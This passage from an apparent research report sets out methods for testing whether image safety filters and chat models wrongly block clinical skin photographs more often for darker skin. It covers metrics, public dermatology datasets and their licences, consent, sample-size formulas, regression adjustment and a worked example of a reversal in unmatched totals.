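The difference between the first and last groups is 5 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 12. The ratio is 3.5, with an interval of about 1.3 to 9.4. A gap probably exists, but its size is very uncertain.

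Both the ratio and the difference are necessary. Rates of 0.10% and 0.35% also have a ratio of 3.5, but the gap would affect only one patient in 400. Rates of 40% and 45% differ by 5 points, but the main problem there is that the filter blocks far too many photographs from everyone. A p-value can't replace either number, because a large enough test will detect even a trivial gap. *Hearsay*, which tested whether refusals depended on the stated patient, reports a measure of effect size for this reason.

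The report should also give the rate for the worst-affected group, although this rate can mislead when there are many small groups. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 4% of photographs at every step of the ten-step Monk scale, and a tester has 50 photographs per step. In more than three out of four such tests, at least one step would show a rate of 8% or higher by chance. A second test on new photographs would show whether the same group had the highest rate again.

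Finally, the report should include the miss rate, the share of truly prohibited images that the filter lets through, because this can also differ by group. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found some evidence that Meta's image generator was less likely to refuse sexualised requests about Black girls than about White or Asian girls. That finding concerns written requests, but an image filter could have the same weakness, and a report on false positives alone would make that leniency look like an improvement.

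### Equal error rates and a shared threshold

A company that found a gap might aim for the same false positive rate in every group. This can conflict with another reasonable rule, that the filter should treat a given score the same way for everyone.

A hypothetical filter gives images one of two scores, 0.8 or 0.01, and blocks those that score above 0.5. In both groups, 80% of the images that score 0.8 are actually prohibited, as are 1% of those that score 0.01, so an image with a given score is equally likely to be prohibited in either group.

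| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images scored 0.8 and blocked | 100 (20 acceptable) | 300 (60 acceptable) |
| Images scored 0.01 and allowed | 900 (891 acceptable) | 700 (693 acceptable) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 911 (2.2%) | 60 of 753 (8.0%) |
| Miss rate | 9 of 89 (10.1%) | 7 of 247 (2.8%) |

The filter wrongly blocks acceptable images from group B almost four times as often, though its scores are equally accurate for both groups. The rates differ because group B uploads more prohibited images, 247 compared with 89. To equalise the rates without improving the filter, the company would have to treat the same score differently in each group. It would also have to estimate each user's skin tone before deciding whether to block a photograph, which many patients would find more objectionable than the gap.

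The conflict between the two rules shrinks as the filter gets better at telling the two kinds of image apart, and a perfect filter would satisfy both. For medical photographs, training the filter on more clinical pictures of dark skin, or giving it the patient's question, would therefore make more sense than setting a separate threshold for each skin tone. The excuse that one group uploads more prohibited images is also weak in a dermatology app, because almost nobody uploads them there.

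### Objections to reporting by group

Small groups give unreliable results, and a company could face accusations of racism over a gap that arose by chance. But if companies leave out small groups, nobody will check the filter for the patients who appear least often in the data. Publishing counts and uncertainty intervals shows how reliable each result is and lets researchers combine several small tests. Regular audits of sampled decisions, which the Oversight Board requested from Meta, would also produce larger samples over time.

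A company that labelled its users' medical photographs by race or skin tone would create a sensitive database that it could misuse or lose. It can avoid this by testing the filter on a fixed set of photographs from people who agreed to have them labelled. Skin tone is a better label than race for this test, because the filter receives the skin's colour but not the patient's racial identity.

Raters will put some photographs in the wrong skin tone group, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the true false positive rates are 2% and 12% in two groups of equal size, and raters misplace 20% of each group's photographs. The measured rates would be 4% and 10%, so the gap would shrink from 10 points to 6. Labeling mistakes are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a finding of no gap than a finding of a large one, unless the mistakes are related to what the filter blocks.

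The best-supported objection is that publishing false positive rates would push companies to loosen their filters, since a company could improve its rate by blocking less of everything. In *CSR-Bench*, Ovis2.5-9B answered 90% of the harmless requests, the most of any open model, but had the worst safety score of all 16 models. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best safety score and answered the fewest harmless requests, 63%, though another table in the paper lists 84%, so the contrast may be smaller.

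Reporting the miss rate alongside the wrongful refusal rate would show whether a company had reduced refusals by letting more harmful content through. A model can do well on both measures. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93% of the harmless requests, more than any other model, and ranked second on safety. A company could also close a gap between skin tones by blocking more photographs of lighter skin, which would help no patient. A report should therefore give the rate for every group as well as the difference between them.

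## A test on clinical photographs by skin tone, lesion and body region

A direct test of image safety filters would compare how often they wrongly flag darker and lighter skin in photographs of the same kind of lesion on the same part of the body. Many of the photographs it would need are already public. The worked example below uses real counts of available photographs and invented flag rates.

### The available photographs

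| Collection | Photographs | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI | Body region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitzpatrick17k, original | 16,577 | 7,755 | 6,089 | 2,168 | no labels |
| Fitzpatrick17k, cleaned | 11,394 | about 5,940 | about 3,650 | about 1,060 | no labels |
| Diverse Dermatology Images | 656 | 208 | 241 | 207 | no labels |
| STI Atlas, as used in a 2025 study | 597 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 274 genital, 27 anal, 296 other |

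Groh and colleagues assembled Fitzpatrick17k from two online dermatology atlases and labelled the photographs by skin type. It has the most photographs of dark skin, but they are unevenly spread across diseases. The published percentages work out to about 1,750 type V–VI pictures of inflammatory and other non-tumour conditions, 200 of benign growths and 210 of cancers. The collection has no pictures of type VI skin for 25 of its 114 conditions. Groh and colleagues also left out several broad categories, including herpes, human papillomavirus (which causes genital warts) and fungal infections. The collection therefore lacks many of the diseases that would lead a patient to photograph their groin.

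Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh checked the collection for errors in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024). Their software found 1,425 pairs of nearly identical pictures, and a reviewer confirmed that 98% were duplicates. In 803 of the pairs (56%), the two pictures had different skin type labels, and in 199 (14%) the labels were more than one step apart. Some pictures had as many as ten copies, so one wrongful flag could be counted ten times. The collection also contained plants, animals and microscope images.

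When Abhishek and colleagues cleaned the dataset, they kept one copy of a duplicated picture if all the labels agreed and deleted every copy if they didn't. They don't give the number of remaining pictures by skin type, so the counts in the table come from their experiments that trained models on one group of skin types at a time. The true counts may be somewhat higher because these experiments don't account for every labelled picture. By these counts, cleaning removed about half of the type V–VI photographs but less than a quarter of types I–II. A filter study could recover some of the removed photographs by keeping one copy of each picture with conflicting labels and asking new raters to label it.

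Diverse Dermatology Images, the Stanford collection of biopsied lesions, is much smaller but has more reliable labels. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tried to match each lesion on type V–VI skin with one on type I–II skin that had the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed within three years of the first. When they found no exact match, they accepted a similar diagnosis. They did not match the type III–IV photographs. Dermatologists' quality scores did not differ significantly between the type I–II and type V–VI photographs, so poor photography is less likely to explain a gap in flags between those groups.

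However, Daneshjou and colleagues did not match the photographs by body region. Most are close-ups because clinic staff took them from about six inches (15 cm) away, and the researchers cropped some further to hide patients' identities. A patient who photographs a groin rash at arm's length would show far more of the body.

A newer Stanford collection, DDI-2, does have labels for body region. According to Stanford University, it contains 665 photographs of 550 Asian patients, and about a quarter of the photographs show rashes. Other labels record surgical ink and rulers, so a tester could check whether a filter flags photographs less often when a ruler suggests a medical setting.

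The best source of genital and anal photographs is STI Atlas, a free teaching collection of sexually transmitted infections. Sun, Yu and colleagues downloaded 945 of its pictures and used 597 in *Radiomics analysis for the early diagnosis of common sexually transmitted infections* (2025). They report 26 anal pictures, but their counts by disease add up to 27. They don't report skin tone. Labelling it would be hard for many of the genital photographs, because 127 of the 274 show lichen sclerosus, a disease that often turns skin white. Sun and colleagues also left out infections with fewer than ten cases. A filter study could use those pictures, because it needs enough genital photographs in total, whatever the infection.

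Published case reports are another source of pictures. *Exploring artificial intelligence for differentiating early syphilis from other skin lesions* collected pictures from them, including some of genitals. But a large, well-labelled collection may be hard to find. *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the research was about mpox and that the results had a high risk of bias.

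### Permission to send the photographs to a company

A researcher can run an open nudity classifier on their own computer, so the photographs never leave it. Testing a chat service means sending the photographs to the company that runs it, which the collections' terms may not allow.

Stanford University permits only personal, non-commercial research with Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), and users may not retransmit, transfer or modify the pictures. DDI-2 has the same terms. Housley and colleagues nevertheless ran 324 of the original DDI photographs through ChatGPT-4o, and Bhagwat and colleagues later uploaded all 656 to two chatbots. These precedents don't show that the agreement allows uploads, so a new study should ask Stanford in writing. The ban on commercial use might also prevent a company from testing its own filter on the photographs without special permission.

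According to IUSTI, an international organisation concerned with sexually transmitted infections, the STI Atlas pictures are free to download for teaching, but users should not redistribute them or change anything except the size. Uploading them to a chat service is arguably redistribution. Groh, Harris and colleagues released Fitzpatrick17k under a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial sharing and adaptation. But the photographs come from the two atlases, and it is unclear whether their owners would permit everything the licence allows.

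US government pictures may be easier to use. CDC's *Clinical Slides* offers photographs of sexually transmitted infections for use in slide shows and documents. According to the University of Washington's *Copyright and Attribution Notices*, nobody needs permission to use images created by government bodies such as the CDC. A researcher would still have to check who took each photograph, because a government website can also host other people's work.

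Even if the copyright holder gives permission, a woman who let a clinic use a photograph of her vulva for teaching did not necessarily consent to sharing it with an AI company. The study would need ethics approval, and ideally a written promise from each provider not to keep the pictures or train on them. The researchers should also remove any photograph that might show a child before uploading anything, because a genital photograph from a medical atlas could lead to a child abuse report like the one about Mark.

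### The steps of the test

1. Remove duplicates, pictures without skin and any photograph that might show a child.
2. Have at least two people label each photograph's skin tone, body region and lesion type, and whether the skin is broken or bleeding.
3. Match photographs of lighter and darker skin on everything in step 2 except skin tone.
4. Submit every photograph several times to each filter and chat model, in random order.
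5. Record whether an upload check, a provider filter, the model itself or an output check stopped the request, and save any error codes and raw scores.
6. Compare the false positive rates of the matched groups.

Raters could practise on images where the skin colour is known. MSKCC, a cancer centre in New York, publishes 4,879 dermoscopic images labelled on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, with readings from a colorimeter, which measures colour directly on the skin. It also provides a comparison of online workers' skin type ratings with ratings made in person. A rater who does well on these images might still make mistakes on phone photographs, where the lighting varies more.

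Software could do some of the sorting. *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* describes a program that finds the skin in a picture and estimates its tone. Its developers used only 22 hand-marked images to check how well it separated out healthy skin, so people should confirm its results.

Some of the duplicates removed in step 1 are pairs from Fitzpatrick17k that show the same lesion with and without a camera flash, or in a wide and a tight crop. Running both pictures through a filter would show how much its score changes when the patient and the lesion stay the same. If turning on the flash changes the score more than the average difference between skin tones, the photographs also need to be matched by lighting.

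In step 4, the tester should ask a chat model a question a patient might ask, such as "What is this rash?", without first telling it to act as a dermatologist. If a company updates its filter during the test, a random order keeps the update from affecting mainly one skin tone.

The repeated uploads cannot replace a larger set of photographs. If 200 photographs each get the same result five times, the 1,000 results contain no more information about the filter's error rate than the first 200.

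Comparing raw scores can show a difference between skin tones that comparing flags doesn't. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 might give clinical photographs of lighter skin an average score of 0.10 and those of darker skin 0.25, yet flag none of them. The flag rates would be equal, but lowering the threshold might create a gap. Many chat services don't reveal their scores, so this comparison would mostly be possible for open classifiers and moderation services.

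### What to match, and what to leave unmatched

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to match photographs on disease. A model trained on skin cancer images had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each category) of 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on the mostly non-cancerous conditions in SCIN. On Diverse Dermatology Images, where diagnoses are more similar across skin tones, the four models tested had gaps of only 0.10 to 0.18 between skin-tone groups. One model did worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest.

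The drop from 0.62 to 0.21 may partly reflect the type of image rather than the disease, because the familiar images were dermoscopic and the SCIN images were ordinary photographs. The skin-tone gaps are also hard to interpret, because Kunwor and colleagues subtracted the lowest of three groups' accuracies from the highest, which can never give a negative result. By a rough calculation, a model with no real gap would typically show one of about 0.12 by chance with only 55 to 77 photographs per group. Researchers testing filters should therefore decide in advance to compare types V–VI with types I–II, rather than whichever groups turn out to be furthest apart.

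The test should match photographs across skin tones by the state of the skin and how much of the body is visible, as well as by diagnosis, even if the exact diagnoses then differ slightly. A filter can respond very differently to a closed blister and a burst one, even when the diagnosis is the same.

The researchers should not match photographs on visible redness, because redness could be one of the ways skin tone affects a filter. Pairing only photographs that look equally red would then remove that part of the effect.

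Strict matching also wastes photographs. If there are 30 photographs of groin rashes on darker skin but only 12 on lighter skin, one-to-one matching discards 18 of the scarcer type V–VI photographs. Keeping them all and adjusting statistically for the differences uses the data better, as long as each kind of photograph includes both skin tones. Housley and colleagues report that the Stanford collection has no basal cell carcinomas on type V–VI skin, for example, so it can't be used to compare skin tones for that cancer.

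### How many photographs are necessary

A study can miss a real gap if it is too small. By convention, researchers choose a sample that would detect a gap of a given size 80% of the time (the power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. For false positive rates p₁ and p₂, the number of photographs in each group is roughly

`n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

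The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk of a false alarm. To distinguish 2% from 4%, the study needs about 1,140 photographs per group. To distinguish 2% from 10%, it needs only about 140. (The formula gives 134, but it is slightly optimistic for small samples.)

Diverse Dermatology Images has enough photographs to detect the larger gap but not the smaller one, 2% of lighter-skin photographs flagged against 4% of darker-skin ones. The cleaned Fitzpatrick17k has about 1,060 photographs of types V–VI, just short of the 1,140 needed for the smaller gap when both groups are the same size. But it has more than five lighter-skin photographs for each darker-skin one, and if the test used five for each, about 830 darker-skin photographs would be enough.

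Labelling mistakes further increase the number of photographs needed. If raters put 10% of each group's photographs in the other group, true rates of 2% and 4% would appear as 2.2% and 3.8%, and the study would need about 1,780 photographs per group instead of 1,140.

Dividing the sample quickly reduces the number of photographs in each group. If the researchers spread the photographs evenly across five body regions and four lesion types, each of the 20 combinations contains only 5% of the sample. The table assumes equal numbers of photographs of lighter and darker skin and a 2% false positive rate for lighter skin.

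| Darker-skin photographs used | Number | Darker-skin rate the test would usually detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned Fitzpatrick17k, all together | 1,060 | about 4% |
| Diverse Dermatology Images, all together | 207 | about 8% |
| Cleaned Fitzpatrick17k, one combination | 53 | about 20% |
| Diverse Dermatology Images, one combination | 10 | about 60% |

The real collections are less even than this, so some combinations of skin tone, lesion and body region would have many photographs and others none. With ten photographs per group, the test would probably miss a difference between skin tones even if the filter wrongly flagged a third of the photographs of darker skin.

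The shortage is worst for genital photographs. If 10% of the 274 photographs in the STI Atlas sample showed type V–VI skin, there would be only 27. If a filter wrongly flagged 30% of the other 247, it would have to flag about 58% of those 27 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap. Existing photographs could therefore reveal a very large skin-tone gap for the groin, but failing to find one would be little evidence against smaller gaps. A more precise answer would probably require new photographs from darker-skinned patients who agreed to this use.

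Researchers can avoid spending most of their effort on common pictures by including only a fraction of them. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) kept only 20% of the eczema cases to make room for rarer conditions, then adjusted the results to account for the missing cases. A filter study could include every groin photograph but only a fifth of the forearm photographs. To estimate the overall false positive rate, the researchers would count each forearm photograph five times.

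### How an unmatched comparison can reverse the result

In this invented example, a filter is stricter with lighter skin on both parts of the body.

| | Lighter skin flagged | Darker skin flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forearm | 36 of 900 (4%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
| Groin | 40 of 100 (40%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| All photographs | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

In the totals, the filter appears biased against darker skin because 40% of the darker-skin photographs show a groin, compared with 10% of the lighter-skin ones, and the filter flags groins far more often. A researcher who looked only at the totals might tell the company to make its filter less sensitive to dark skin, which would widen the existing gap.

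A logistic regression can take body region and lesion type into account without dividing the sample into 20 separate tests. It models the probability p that the filter flags a photograph as

`log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × darker skin + c × region + d × lesion type`

"Darker skin" is 1 for types V–VI and 0 for types I–II. Region and lesion type are coded the same way, with a separate term for each option. The number b measures the difference between skin tones when region and lesion type are the same. Raising e to the power of b gives an odds ratio, the odds of a flag on darker skin divided by the odds on lighter skin.

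For the forearm, the odds are 12 to 588 on darker skin and 36 to 864 on lighter skin, a ratio of about 0.49. For the groin, the ratio is 0.50. All the lesions in this example are of one type, so the regression would give an odds ratio of about 0.5. The totals alone give about 1.5, which would mean higher odds on darker skin.

The regression gains precision by assuming that the odds ratio for skin tone is the same in every body region. The researchers can test this assumption by adding a term that lets the skin-tone effect differ between, say, the groin and the forearm. But this test needs many more photographs than the main comparison, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. The analysis should also include the collection each photograph came from, because a Stanford close-up and an atlas picture differ in ways that the other labels don't cover. It should also group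 photographs of the same patient, since the 656 pictures in Diverse Dermatology Images show 570 people.

Logistic regression also has trouble when a filter flags very few photographs. If the filter flags none of the darker-skin photographs, ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate of b. Penalised regression, which limits extreme estimates, still works, but it can't make up for the lack of data. With only 15 flags in total, the researchers should probably report the counts and a simple comparison instead of a model with ten terms.

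*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, recommends choosing the subgroups in advance. This matters here because there are many possible comparisons. If a study ran independent tests on six filters that had no skin-tone gap, it would have a 26% chance of falsely finding a gap in at least one of them at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers could name one main comparison for each filter before the test and use a stricter level, such as 5% divided by six.

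The unadjusted rates are still worth publishing. If darker-skinned patients upload more groin photographs, the service blocks their photographs more often, whatever the cause. The adjusted result shows whether the filter treats similar photographs differently by skin tone. If it doesn't, the company could still help these patients by improving how the filter handles groin photographs.

### Changing the skin tone in the same photograph

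Even a well-matched pair of photographs shows two different people. Editing one photograph to make versions with lighter and darker skin would keep the lesion's shape, the pose and the background the same. It would also make better use of a small sample, because each photograph would be compared with versions of itself.

Suppose researchers make a lighter and a darker version of each of 300 photographs. A filter flags 10 of the lighter versions and 20 of the darker ones. It flags six photographs in both versions, four only in the lighter version and 14 only in the darker one. If skin tone made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 14 would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the same totals came from two unrelated sets of 300 photographs, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 6%.

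The main difficulty is deciding whether to recolour the lesion. If the software darkens only the healthy skin, it might produce a bright pink rash on dark brown skin, which few patients have. If it also turns the rash purple or brown, the picture is more realistic, but the lesion is no longer the same. A study could try both. If a gap in flagging rates appeared only when the rash changed colour too, that would suggest the filter responds to redness more than to the tone of the surrounding skin.

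Editing can also leave traces that a filter reacts to, such as smoother texture or an odd edge around the lesion. One control is to run each photograph through the same software without changing its skin tone. If the filter flags 9 of 300 originals and 18 of these control versions, the editing has doubled the flags. The researchers should also test both darkening light skin and lightening dark skin. If darkening increases flags and lightening reduces them, skin tone is a plausible cause. If both increase flags, the editing is a more likely cause.

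In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 to generate pictures of plain skin and added blue and purple dots, like the ink dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The dots made an open model more likely to call the skin malignant. When the prompt included worked examples, the effect persisted on dark skin (types V–VI) but disappeared on light skin (types I–II). Traces left by editing a photograph could also affect a filter differently on light and dark skin, so the test needs controls for both light and dark originals.

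Fully synthetic photographs avoid the privacy problem but are even less certain to resemble what patients upload. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that image generators can under-represent dark skin and produce diagnostically unreliable pictures of skin disease. A generator's safety filter may also block genital pictures, which are in shortest supply.

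The terms of the two Stanford collections and STI Atlas also rule out changing the skin colour in their photographs. JDD's *IMAGE USE POLICY*, which covers an atlas of skin disease on all skin tones, forbids colour changes without written permission. The edited part of the study would therefore need either agreement from a collection's owners or a small set of new photographs from patients who had consented to both the editing and the uploads.
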